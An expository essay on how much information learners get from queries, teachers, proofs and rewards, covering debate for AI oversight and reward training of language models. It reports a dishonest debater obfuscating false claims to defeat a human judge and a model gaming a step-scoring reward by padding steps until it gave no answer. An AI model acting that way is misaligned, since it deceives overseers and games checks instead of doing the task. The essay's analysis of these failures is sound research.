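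The learner can use one equivalence query to guess an automaton that accepts nothing. The only possible counterexample is the password, so the reply provides 20 bits. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no learner can identify every automaton with a polynomial number of queries if the teacher answers a wrong guess with just "no", without a counterexample.

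Equivalence queries alone aren't enough either. *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* (Angluin, 1990) proves this with a hypothetical teacher who always picks a counterexample that rules out very few candidates. The learner would do best to guess the majority vote of all the remaining candidates, because any counterexample would then eliminate at least half of them. But the learner must present its guesses as automata, and the majority vote may not correspond to any automaton of reasonable size.

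A counterexample picked at random can contain almost no information. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (2026) considers a learner trying to identify a linear function with d coefficients, in arithmetic modulo a prime p. The learner's guess and the target can disagree on nearly every input, so picking a counterexample at random is almost the same as picking any input at random. If the teacher doesn't also give the correct value, the counterexample provides on the order of 1/p bits. Identifying the target takes d log₂ p bits, so the learner needs on the order of dp log p guesses.

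### What random examples leave undone

A learner that can't ask questions and instead receives random strings, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected", can always build an automaton that fits them. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) describes the obvious method, storing all the strings in a branching tree with a label at the end of each. The tree is about as large as the sample and doesn't help classify new strings, so the learner should look for a small automaton instead.

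A modest sample is enough to single out a good one. An automaton with n states and k letters has kn transitions, each leading to one of n states, and each state either accepts or doesn't. There are therefore at most n^(kn) × 2ⁿ such automata, which makes

kn log₂ n + n bits

For 100 states and two letters, this is about 1,430 bits. The number of distinct targets is smaller, since renaming the states of an automaton gives the same target. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026) uses a tighter bound with leading term (k − 1)n log₂ n.

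An automaton is bad here if it mislabels more than 1 per cent of strings drawn from the same distribution as the examples. The probability that a given bad automaton fits m random examples is below 0.99ᵐ. There are at most 2¹⁴³⁰ candidates, so with about 100,000 examples, the chance that any bad one fits them all is below one in a thousand. A learner with unlimited computing time could then test every 100-state automaton and keep any that fits.

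In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994), Kearns and Valiant proved that no fast method can replace this exhaustive search unless it also breaks standard cryptography. Their argument uses RSA, a common encryption system. The owner of an RSA key multiplies two secret primes to get a number N, then publishes N and an exponent e. Anyone can encrypt a message x by computing the remainder when xᵉ is divided by N. Decrypting requires a private exponent d, which is easy to compute from the two primes but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to compute without them.

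With N = 33 and e = 3, the message 5 is encrypted as 26, the remainder when 5³ = 125 is divided by 33. An eavesdropper who wants to learn decryption from examples can make as many as she likes by choosing messages and encrypting them herself. Kearns and Valiant label each encrypted message with the last binary digit of the original, which is 1 here because 5 is odd.

To make the rule as simple as possible, they add repeated squares of the encrypted number to each example. For 26, the first three entries are 26, 16 and 25 (the remainders of 26, 26² and 26⁴). The private exponent is 7, which is 1 + 2 + 4, so its owner multiplies the three entries to get 10,400, and the remainder is 5. For keys of realistic size, a small circuit can do this calculation. The circuit has an equivalent Boolean formula of moderate size, and Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth had already shown how to turn the problem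 of learning such formulas into one of learning finite automata.

A fast learner of automata could therefore predict the last digit of an encrypted message. Cryptographers had already shown that anyone who can predict this digit even slightly better than chance can recover the whole message. So if RSA is secure, no fast algorithm can learn these automata from random examples, even to an accuracy barely above 50 per cent. This holds whether the learner writes its answer as an automaton or in some other form.

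Every example in this construction includes N and e, which together determine the primes, the private exponent and the entire target. A learner that knows the construction therefore has all the information about the target after one example. By Shannon's measure, the teacher adds zero bits after that, and can help only by supplying results the learner would otherwise have to compute.

Yet L* learns these automata quickly, because the answers to its membership queries in effect decrypt messages of its choice. It doesn't need equivalence queries if an approximate answer is good enough. Angluin explains that the learner can instead test its guess on random labelled strings. Any error serves as a counterexample, and if none turns up, the guess is probably close to the target. Kearns and Valiant conclude that membership queries provably increase what a learner can do if the cryptography is secure.

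For the 100-state example, the limit of 31,000 membership queries is more than 20 times the number of bits needed to specify the target by Shannon's count, but the learner can easily use each answer. The teacher doesn't need exceptional computing power either, because running the target on a string and comparing two automata are both quick for anyone who has the target.

Angluin and Kharitonov showed in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* that even with membership queries, it is infeasible to learn Boolean formulas or sets of strings defined by combining several automata. The proof relies on encryption systems that stay secure against an attacker who can have other messages decrypted on request.

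### Lessons that the teacher chooses

In L*, the learner chooses the strings, although the teacher knows which ones matter. A threshold on a line is the easiest way to see how much a teacher can save by choosing instead. Suppose there are 1,023 numbered points, and every point from some unknown threshold upward is labelled "yes". The threshold can lie in 1,024 places, counting the case where every label is "no".

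A learner that asks about the middle point, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on, needs 10 questions. One that receives random labelled points needs about 1,500 on average, because it can't be certain until it has seen the two points on either side of the threshold. A teacher can present just those two points. Their labels carry at most 2 of the 10 bits needed to locate the threshold, and the rest comes from the teacher's choice of points.

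Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns formalised this idea in 1995 as the *teaching dimension*, the number of well-chosen labelled examples that is enough to identify any target in a given class. For thresholds it is 2. For the 20-digit passwords it is 1, since the teacher can show the password. But if the class also includes an automaton that rejects everything, the teaching dimension is 1,048,576, because the teacher must show every password with the label "no" to rule them all out.

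The teaching dimension assumes that the learner understands each example. *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding* (Taşkesen, 2026) instead models a learner for whom a lesson is noise until the learner knows the prerequisites. Each learner starts with some concepts and has rules for which further concepts these unlock. One learner goes from counting to addition, then to objects arranged in rows and columns, then to multiplication. Another also starts from counting but needs to understand rows and columns before it can understand addition.

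The time to teach a concept in this model has two lower limits. One is the number of steps from what the learner knows to the target, and the other depends on how many usable bits the learner needs to identify the target. Either learner in the arithmetic example needs three lessons to reach multiplication, and two lessons can't succeed, however good they are. A school with ten lessons to share among five such pupils would teach multiplication to none of them if it gave each pupil two lessons, but to three of them if it gave three pupils three lessons each. A class with both types of learner needs four lessons (addition, rows and columns, addition again, then multiplication), because the second type can't use the first lesson. Taşkesen shows that with many types of learner, a common course can be slower than individual teaching by a factor proportional to the number of types.

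These sharp thresholds follow from the assumption that a premature lesson conveys nothing. A pupil who writes down a lesson she can't yet follow and rereads it a month later would avoid some of the delay. Even so, the number of bits a message carries depends on the receiver as well as the message.

### Short messages and large effects

A source with more knowledge or computing power than the learner can sometimes answer many questions with a short message. Suppose the learner wants to know, for each of 1,000 computer programs, whether it would eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no general method can decide this. But if a source tells the learner how many of the programs stop, which takes just under 10 bits, the learner can run them all side by side until that many have stopped. This may take an extremely long time, but the learner then knows that the rest will run forever.

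The learner also has to trust the source. If the number is too high, the learner waits forever. If the number is too low, the learner wrongly concludes that some programs never stop.

Complexity theorists study a version with limited computing time. An *advice string* is a message of moderate length that helps a fast algorithm with every input of a given size. The same string has to serve for all those inputs, so it can't just list the answers. Even so, one bit of advice for each input size is enough to solve some problems that no algorithm can solve unaided. But advice appears to have limits. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that if short advice could make every problem with quickly checkable solutions easy, then a large hierarchy of apparently harder problems would collapse to its second level. Most complexity theorists doubt that the hierarchy collapses this way.

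John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, asked a similar question about action: how many bits of optimisation can one bit of observation add? He imagined an actor who receives a random goal and tries to steer an outcome towards it, and he measured optimisation as the number of bits an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome. Suppose the outcome is 1 if the actor's choice of 0 or 1 differs from a hidden coin toss, and 0 if they match. Seeing the coin takes the actor from no control over the outcome to full control, so one bit of observation adds one bit of optimisation. Wentworth conjectured that the gain could never exceed the number of bits observed.

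The conjecture is false, as another password example shows. Suppose the actor can set a million bits of the outcome, but only if it enters the right 50-bit password. Guessing blindly gives it about a billionth of a bit of control on average, while learning those 50 bits gives it a million. Even one observed bit can add an enormous amount of control if, for example, it doubles the chance that a very long message gets through. Wentworth came to expect that one bit can at most roughly double an actor's optimisation, since an actor who can't see the bit can guess it and be right half the time. He did not prove this, and the rule can't be exact, because in the coin example one observed bit raises optimisation from zero to one bit.

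Some people who replied felt the password was a cheat, because it works only in a world where someone has already built the lock. One tried to count the actor's knowledge of the world's rules as well as the observed bits. Written out in full, that knowledge took more bits than the optimisation it made possible. He doubted that this was a general law, because rules with regular patterns can have short descriptions.

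### Checking a source that the learner does not trust

A learner can't rely on advice from a source that might lie, but it can use a proof from that source if the proof is easy to check. Such a proof is helpful when it is hard to find. For example, finding a factor of 8051 takes some work, but one division confirms that 83 is a factor. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a quickly checkable proof. The learner needs a source that has found the proof, but it doesn't need to trust that source. The proof saves the learner work only if the problem is hard to solve unaided, and nobody has proved that any problem in NP is hard in this sense.

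If the learner may also question the source, it can check much more. For example, a judge who can't tell red from green can test a source's claim that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. She hides the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the source whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the source could only guess, and would answer correctly in all 20 of 20 rounds about once in a million attempts.

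An *interactive proof* applies this method to mathematics. Suppose the source claims to know the sum of a polynomial over all 2¹⁰⁰ ways of setting 100 variables to 0 or 1. The judge can compute any single term but not the sum. She asks for the sum with the first variable left open. This is a short polynomial s(X), and she checks that s(0) + s(1) equals the claimed total. She then picks a random number r and asks the source to justify s(r) in the same way, with the second variable left open.

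If the claimed total is false, s must be the wrong polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree at most D agree on at most D values, so s(r) is almost certainly wrong too, and the source has to defend another false claim. After 100 rounds every variable has a value, and the judge computes the last term herself. If D is 3 and the arithmetic is modulo a prime near 2⁶¹, the probability that the judge accepts a false claim is below one in a quadrillion.

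In 1990 Adi Shamir extended this technique to all of PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time. PSPACE includes deciding which player can force a win in many board games, if the number of moves is limited. The judge needs only polynomial time and random numbers that the source can't predict. The source may need far more computing time, and it doesn't have to be honest.

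Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using two debaters with opposite interests to help a human judge supervise more capable AI systems. For example, a judge checking the claim that White can force a win in a certain game within 100 moves can't explore every line of play, but she can have one debater play White and the other Black, and see who wins. If both play perfectly, White wins exactly when the claim is true. Any problem in PSPACE can be turned into such a game, so a polynomial-time judge can settle it by checking the end of one debate. A judge working alone can settle only problems solvable in polynomial time, and one who reads a single argument can settle problems in NP.

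The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which could take exponential computing time, and that the judge never errs about the final position. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020 how debate can fail without perfect play. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into so many steps that the honest debater can't find the error, even though they know there is one. The judge then can't distinguish this argument from a sound one.

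*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates in which the honest side needs only polynomial time, even if its opponent has exponentially more. In return, these debates can no longer settle every problem in PSPACE, because the honest debater must be able to carry out the disputed computation step by step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same researchers, addresses arguments whose errors are hard to find. One debater breaks a claim into parts, and the other estimates the probability that each part is true instead of locating the error. The honest side can then win with about as much computing as its opponent uses, provided that small errors in those probabilities don't change the final answer.

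## Right-or-wrong rewards: few bits and large gains

Many language models are trained using a program that compares the model's final answer with an answer key and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The result carries at most 1 bit, however long the model's response is. Yet training on these results has produced large gains in mathematics and programming.

A language model first learns to predict text one token at a time, which produces a *base model*. The base model is then trained on feedback. Each complete attempt at a task is an *episode*, and an *outcome reward* is a single score for the whole episode.

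### From a score to a changed model

Most training on outcome rewards uses a *policy-gradient* method. Suppose the answer to a problem is 17. The model writes four solutions, sampling each token from its own probabilities, and they end in 21, 17, 12 and 21. The checking program scores them 0, 1, 0 and 0. The training program subtracts the average score, 1/4, from each score to get the *advantages*, which are 3/4 for the correct solution and −1/4 for each of the others. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make every token of the correct solution slightly more likely and every token of the others slightly less likely, in proportion to the advantage. The cycle repeats with the updated model on more problems.

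For one episode, the update is

G = A × S

Here A is the advantage, and S is the direction of parameter change that makes that attempt more likely. Every token in an attempt has the same A, so if a correct solution includes a pointless detour, the detour becomes more likely too. Only further attempts can correct this.

Nothing in S comes from the answer key. The model wrote the attempt itself, and S follows from the attempt and the current parameters. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a research post by John Schulman and others at that company, turns this observation into a proof. Let R be the unknown rule that decides which attempts earn a reward. Given the history of training so far, S is independent of R, so the data processing inequality yields

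I(G; R | history) ≤ I(A; R | S, history) ≤ H(A)

The update therefore can't contain more information about the rule than the entropy of the score. For right-or-wrong rewards, this entropy is at most 1 bit per episode, however many parameters the model has.

The limit applies to policy-gradient methods, not to every learner that receives rewards. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a learner that also trains itself to predict what it observes could get more information from the same episode. The proof also assumes that the attempt contains no outside information about the rule. An agent that runs a program and reads the error messages may receive such information before it gets any reward.

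In mathematics, a right-or-wrong verdict usually provides only information that a model could have worked out from the problem with enough computation. (No calculation would reveal the answer format that the checking program expects, though.) The bit counts below therefore measure the uncertainty of a model whose computation is limited.

### What a verdict carries at different pass rates

The amount of information in a verdict depends on the pass rate p, the probability that an attempt succeeds. The verdict's entropy is H(p), the same formula used for the adviser who makes mistakes, so it is highest when p is 50 per cent.

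| Pass rate | Bits per verdict, H(p) | Shift to certain success, log₂(1/p) | Bits in all verdicts up to the first success, H(p)/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 6.6 | 8.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 10.0 | 11.4 |

The third column shows how far the model has to move. Let P be the model's probability distribution over attempts, and let Q be the same distribution with all the failures removed. Each successful attempt y then has probability Q(y) = P(y)/p, so

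D(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(y) log₂(Q(y)/P(y)) = log₂(1/p)

No distribution that always succeeds is closer to P than this. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts is therefore only about 10 bits from one that solves it every time.

The verdicts can supply that many bits, but slowly. At a pass rate of 0.1 per cent, the model writes a thousand solutions on average to get one success, and their verdicts together carry 11.4 bits. If the model writes 32 solutions per problem, 97 per cent of these groups contain no success. All the scores in such a group are the same, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it.

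The rate is far worse for a model that starts with no knowledge. Suppose the answer is a single token from a vocabulary of 100,000, and the model guesses at random. Seeing the correct token would give it 16.6 bits, while finding out whether one guess was right gives it about 0.0002 bits. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a personal blog post, reports that 60 small training runs on memorising a random number fit the expected pattern, and that learning took far more episodes with right-or-wrong feedback than with labels.

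Raising a model's pass rate from one in 100,000 to one in ten takes four tenfold improvements. If each takes a similar amount of computing, as trends in text training suggest, three quarters of the computing goes to pass rates below one in 100, where a verdict carries less than a tenth of a bit. Outcome rewards therefore become practical only once other training has raised the pass rate to a reasonable level. This also biases any survey of successful reward training, because models learn mostly from problems they could already solve occasionally.

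### Counting the bits in a training run

Thinking Machines Lab used the one-bit limit to predict how much storage reward training needs. Its experiments compared full training, which updates every parameter, with LoRA adapters of different sizes. One experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B, a base model with 8 billion parameters, on MATH, a dataset of competition problems. The model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, so it received about 320,000 verdicts, which carry at most one bit each, or 40 kilobytes in total.

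The smallest adapter has about 3 million parameters. Adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter in memorisation tests, so this one could hold 6 to 10 million bits, roughly 20 to 30 times what the rewards could supply. As predicted, it matched the peak accuracy of full training to within experimental noise. In a larger test with harder problems and another model, Qwen3-8B, the learning curves were nearly identical for adapters of every size and for full training.

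The same kinds of adapter did run out of storage when they learned from worked examples. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that typical text carries about 1 bit per token, so an example with thousands of tokens can supply thousands of bits. In these tests, small adapters kept pace at first and then fell behind, with the smallest falling behind soonest. This contrast with right-or-wrong rewards supports the capacity explanation.

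The limit of 320,000 bits is generous, because attempts at the same problem share an answer key, and a verdict on an answer that the program has already marked adds nothing. If a model's 32 attempts at a problem end in five different answers, the verdicts have six possible outcomes (one of the five is right, or none is), so they carry at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. With five answers per problem, the whole run would supply at most 26,000 bits.

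DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason from rewards in 10,400 training steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. That makes 5.3 million attempts. Each reward provides at most one bit, so the total is at most 5.3 million bits, or only about two thirds of a megabyte. Thinking Machines Lab predicts that a small adapter could reproduce the result but did not test this.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compares reward training with text training in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimates that predicting a token yields up to 16 bits at the start of text training and about 3 bits for most of it. In reward training, a model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets a verdict, so it gets less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that a software task that takes a person an hour or more would take the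 model a million tokens, which would yield less than one bit in total. By his estimates, the shift from text to rewards cuts the information available from a given amount of computing by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

Ord stresses that these are upper limits and that a model may not learn everything it receives. A reward that gives partial credit can carry more than 1 bit, although he doubts that a model could use more than a few bits. He also notes that information about success is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a web page matters little.

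### An update of 26 bytes

An adapter with 3 million parameters has so much room to spare that it says little about how much a model needs to store. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, looked for the smallest update that works. (The first author also led the random-string tests of memorisation described earlier.)

Their method, TinyLoRA, leaves all the original parameters fixed. For each weight matrix W in the network, it finds the directions along which W acts most strongly. It then adds a change built from those directions:

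W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions of W, and the P matrices are random and never change. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which many matrices can share. With 13 such numbers, each one scales a fixed, random combination of adjustments throughout the model.

In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7.6-billion-parameter model that had already had some training in following instructions, was trained on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school-level maths word problems. In each of three passes through the data, it attempted every problem four times and earned a reward only when its final answer exactly matched the key. Training 13 parameters of 16 bits each (26 bytes) raised its accuracy on separate test problems from 76 to 91 per cent. Training 120 parameters raised it to 95 per cent, and training a single parameter raised it by 4 points.

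The rewards in this experiment carried at most 90,000 bits. The update could hold only 208 bits, less than 0.25% of that maximum, but the model still made most of the gain.

Imitation did much worse with updates of the same size. When the model learned by predicting the tokens of worked solutions, it reached 83 per cent with 13 trained parameters and 84 per cent with 120. Imitation worked best with updates of at least a million parameters. Morris and colleagues caution that the solutions came from outside the model, so the two methods differed in the source of the text as well as in the kind of feedback. Imitating the model's own correct solutions might have given a different result.

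Within the Qwen2.5 family, the larger the model, the fewer trained parameters it needed to reach 95 per cent of the best performance. Updates with the fewest trained parameters barely helped the smallest models.

Morris and colleagues also trained on harder problems and tested on six sets of questions. An update of 196 parameters gave the same 7B model 87 per cent of the average improvement from full training. With Qwen2.5-7B-Math, a version specialised for mathematics, 196 parameters gave 29 per cent of the improvement and 392 gave 70 per cent. An update of 392 parameters takes up less than a kilobyte.

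### Whether the skill was already in the model

The trained model's methods for solving word problems must come from what the original model stored. The original model, the fixed TinyLoRA procedure and 208 bits are enough to reconstruct the trained model. The procedure's random matrices contain no mathematics, and 208 bits are too few to spell out the methods. This establishes part of the conclusion that the model could already do the mathematics and that training merely brought it out.

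But a short message can have large effects, as with the 50-bit password that gave control over a million bits. The size of the update limits how much information the model gained, but not how much its behaviour changed or how much computing it took to find the right 208 bits. We also can't infer from the size whether the original model would have solved the same problems with more attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

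Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style. For example, it may have learned to write longer solutions, which earlier research had linked to better results in mathematics. In their runs on harder problems, larger updates tended to produce longer responses and higher rewards.

The untrained model's starting score on GSM8K is 76 per cent in one table but 88.2 per cent in another table of the same paper. Morris and colleagues took the higher figure from a different research group, so a different prompt or a more lenient reading of the answers may explain the gap. If so, changing how the test was run raised the score by 12 points, nearly as much as the 15 points from training. The 13-parameter update trained on harder problems added only 3.6 points on GSM8K when measured from 88.2 per cent. The gains on harder tests are more convincing.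 On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the same update raised accuracy from 64.6 to 74.6 per cent, although that starting score also came from the other group.

The model may also have seen the test. Morris and colleagues cite research suggesting that Qwen models' text training included similar problems. If so, a small update could help a model recall answers instead of working them out. Thinking Machines Lab chose Llama for its main reward experiments partly because Qwen's training data included material that improves mathematics, which makes it harder to isolate what a model learns from rewards.

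Llama models needed larger updates. They hardly improved with fewer than five trained parameters, and reached 85 per cent on GSM8K with about 500, or one kilobyte. Morris and colleagues estimate that Qwen needs about a tenth as many parameters as Llama for the same performance. The extreme figure of 26 bytes may therefore reflect Qwen's earlier training. The broader finding depends less on the choice of model, since even a kilobyte is 8,000 bits, less than a tenth of the maximum information the rewards could carry.

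Tuning could also have raised the scores. For each update size, the researchers tried seven learning rates (which set the size of each training step) and reported the best result, averaged over three runs. They don't mention using a separate set of problems to choose the rate. Picking one of seven settings adds less than 3 bits to the update, so it doesn't affect the storage argument, but the best of seven noisy results tends to look better than it is. This bias is unlikely to explain the 8-point difference between rewards and imitation, because the researchers searched for the best learning rate at every update size.

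The evidence suggests that a large model that has already learned a great deal from text can improve a lot at school and competition mathematics by storing very little new information. This conclusion is limited because all the experiments concern mathematics, and the models could already solve many of the problems before the reward training.

### Why a few bits can be enough

If the model already has the skill, that is enough to explain how a small update can raise its pass rate from 76 to 91 per cent. If every problem had the same pass rate, that rise would require a shift of only about 0.11 bits per problem. If this explanation is right, small updates should fail when the model lacks the skill. The explanation also fits the finding that larger models need smaller updates, since larger models usually learn more from text.

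Morris and colleagues propose a different reason, which is that right-or-wrong rewards mainly reinforce the features of a solution that affect whether it is correct. Suppose half of a model's solutions begin with "Okay" and half include a check of the result, and only the check affects whether the answer is right. Over many attempts, the updates for and against "Okay" cancel out, while the updates towards checking add up. A model that imitates a worked solution learns the opening word, the phrasing and the layout along with the check, and all of them take up capacity.

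On this view, a reward gives the model a little information about exactly the outcome the trainer wants. Text gives it far more information, but most of that concerns the next word, and the useful part can be hard to pick out from the rest. This would explain why imitation needs larger updates and why a few hundred steps of reward training can produce a gain that further text training would not. But rewards still supply few bits, however relevant those bits are. By Ord's estimates, GPT-4 learned from about 10 trillion tokens at around 3 bits each. That total is over 5 million times the maximum in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rewards, so rewards on that scale are unlikely to teach a model language from scratch.

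Ord hypothesizes that the explanation is that rewards teach a narrow range of skills. Game-playing programs trained on rewards far surpassed human players at Go or at individual Atari games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Text training covers thousands of subjects at once, including many that the developers never thought about. Ord therefore expects reward training to produce deep improvements in the chosen tasks and fewer unplanned improvements elsewhere.

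These explanations are compatible, and the experiments so far can't separate them. The first two predict different results for a task that a model almost never solves but that takes few bits to describe, such as applying an unfamiliar rule. If the advantage of rewards comes from their relevance, they should still need less storage than imitation once the model has had enough successes to learn from. If it comes from the model's existing skill, the advantage should shrink. In mathematics, both explanations predict the same result because the models already have plenty of skill and the rewards are highly relevant.

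None of these accounts includes the computation used to produce the attempts. A verdict on a 10,000-token solution carries at most 1 bit, but when the update makes that solution more likely, the model keeps the result of a long calculation that it would otherwise have had to search for again. As with the factor of 8051, the number of bits is a poor measure of the work saved.

### A score for every token

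A source that comments on each step can supply more than 1 bit per episode. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes a solution and a stronger teacher model reads it. For every token that the student wrote, the reward is

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

The reward is negative if the teacher was less likely than the learner to write that token at that point. A 5,000-token solution therefore gets 5,000 scores instead of one. The teacher only has to read the solution, which takes much less computing than writing one.

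Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) compares on-policy distillation to having a chess coach grade every move, and outcome rewards to learning only who won. In one example, a student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, when the answer was zero because the ice melts. The teacher penalised the tokens that began the misleading phrases, but not the wrong final answer, because it followed predictably from what the student had already written.

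Distillation from a teacher can take much less computation than training on outcome rewards. The Qwen3 team reports that outcome rewards raised a model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest from 55.0 to 67.6 per cent in 17,920 hours of processor time, while distillation raised it from the same starting point to 74.4 per cent in 1,800 hours. Thinking Machines Lab then used distillation to raise a similar model from 60 to 70 per cent in about 150 training steps. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) cites this result as independent confirmation that the method is efficient. These comparisons leave out the computation used to train the teacher.

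The scores reflect the teacher's habits, which may not be correct. They also apply only to tokens that the student writes. A student that has never seen a company's internal documents is very unlikely to write the facts in them, so the teacher has nothing to reward. Thinking Machines Lab therefore starts with ordinary imitation, which can make entirely new tokens likely, and then uses distillation.

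Counting scores also overstates how much the student learns. Yao, Dou and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, took 64 solutions to a single problem, all written by a student with 1.5 billion parameters. In separate runs, they trained the student on the teacher's scores for the opening tokens of each solution, from the first 128 up to the first 7,168. Scores beyond the first 1,024 tokens hardly improved the student's accuracy on contest problems.

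To find out whether the later scores were useless or just repetitive, the researchers divided the first 4,096 tokens into four equal blocks and trained the student on one block at a time. Training on any block closed about 92 per cent of the gap between student and teacher within that block. It also closed between 46 and 70 per cent of the gap in the other three blocks, where the student had received no scores. Much of the information in the teacher's scores was therefore repeated throughout the solution. When messages overlap, their joint entropy is less than the sum of their separate entropies, so the number of tokens is a poor guide to the number of bits.

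Yao and colleagues used this overlap to save computing. They stopped the student's solutions at randomly chosen lengths, mostly short ones but sometimes the full length. In mathematics, this gave 63.2 per cent accuracy with 45 per cent of the computing per training step, compared with 62.5 per cent accuracy with complete solutions. Cutting the solutions even shorter reduced accuracy to about 58 per cent, so the later scores did contain some information that the earlier ones lacked. The block experiment used one problem and one small student, and the overlap may differ for other problems and students.

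A signal can score every token while adding almost no outside information. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Compression*, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a single model as both teacher and student. The teacher was instructed to be concise, and the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities at each token without seeing that instruction. The method uses no correct answers, so the only outside content is the problems and the instruction.

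*SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) starts from an outcome reward. The model reads its own attempt and the right-or-wrong verdict, writes a short note on what went wrong, and then uses a copy of itself that has seen the note as the teacher. If the verdict is the only thing that came from outside, the data processing inequality limits the outside information to 1 bit, however many scores the model derives from it. The paper therefore can't be right, in the Shannon sense, that this turns a fixed number of bits per episode into a number that grows with the length of the attempt. The extra scores come from computation, which may work out which steps deserve the credit or blame. The paper reports 73.3 per cent on AIME 2024 with 8 per cent of the computing that a larger programme of imitation would use.

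If denser rewards put more information into a model, the model might also need a larger adapter. Gernitis (2026) tested this in a Stanford student project, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, by training a model with 1.7 billion parameters on MATH problems with one score per solution, per reasoning step or per token. With all three, the smallest adapter did as well as full training, within the noise of a test with only 100 problems. Gernitis concludes that the amount of information in the reward doesn't determine how large an adapter needs to be. But each run had only 1,600 attempts, so even the densest reward may not have provided enough information to fill the smallest adapter.

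The least dense of the three rewards produced the most accurate model. Accuracy rose from about 38 per cent to 52 per cent with one verdict per solution, and to 43 per cent with a teacher's score for every token. With a score for each reasoning step, it peaked at 48 per cent and then fell to zero, because the model increased its reward by adding steps and eventually filled all the available space without giving an answer. The program that scored the steps had no access to the answer key and judged only whether each step looked plausible.

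## Whether rewards teach a model to solve what it could not solve before

If an update of 13 numbers can raise a model's score on school mathematics by 15 points, the model probably had most of the skill before the update. Researchers check this by giving the base model more attempts. If the base model, with enough attempts, solves every problem that the trained model solves, then training only raised the probability of solutions that the base model could already write.

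The measure is pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k independent attempts, averaged over all the problems in a test. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10 per cent of its attempts and problem B in 2 per cent, and that training on rewards changes these rates to 90 per cent and zero. On a single attempt, the trained model's average success rate is 45 per cent and the base model's is 6 per cent. If one success in several attempts counts as solving a problem, the base model's average becomes slightly higher at 14 attempts per problem. At 256 attempts, the base model solves both problems almost every time, while the trained model still solves only A.

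### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training on right-or-wrong rewards in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, and found this pattern almost everywhere. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. They gave each model 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem, depending on the test. In their comparisons on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures, they usually started from a model already trained to follow instructions.

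The trained models solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt per problem. The base models caught up between tens and hundreds of attempts, and then overtook the trained models on every mathematics benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Two models that other groups had trained to do well on the AIME 2024 contest began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models, but they also lost their lead as the number of attempts increased.

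Longer training widened the gap at both ends. Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Averages can hide gains on some problems behind losses on others, so comparing which problems each model solved is more informative. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In one block of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

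A smaller experiment had a similar result. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identifies 29 school-level problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after training on rewards. Before this training, the model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. But its average success rate on them was already 23.5 per cent, so they were never far beyond its ability. The paper attributes most of the gain from short training to formatting, and finds a modest improvement in reasoning when training continues longer.

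Yue and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from the written solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. Unlike the models trained with rewards, it solved clearly more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. DeepSeek-R1's solutions contained methods that the smaller model would rarely or never have written itself, which a right-or-wrong verdict does not provide.

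### Rewards need a first success

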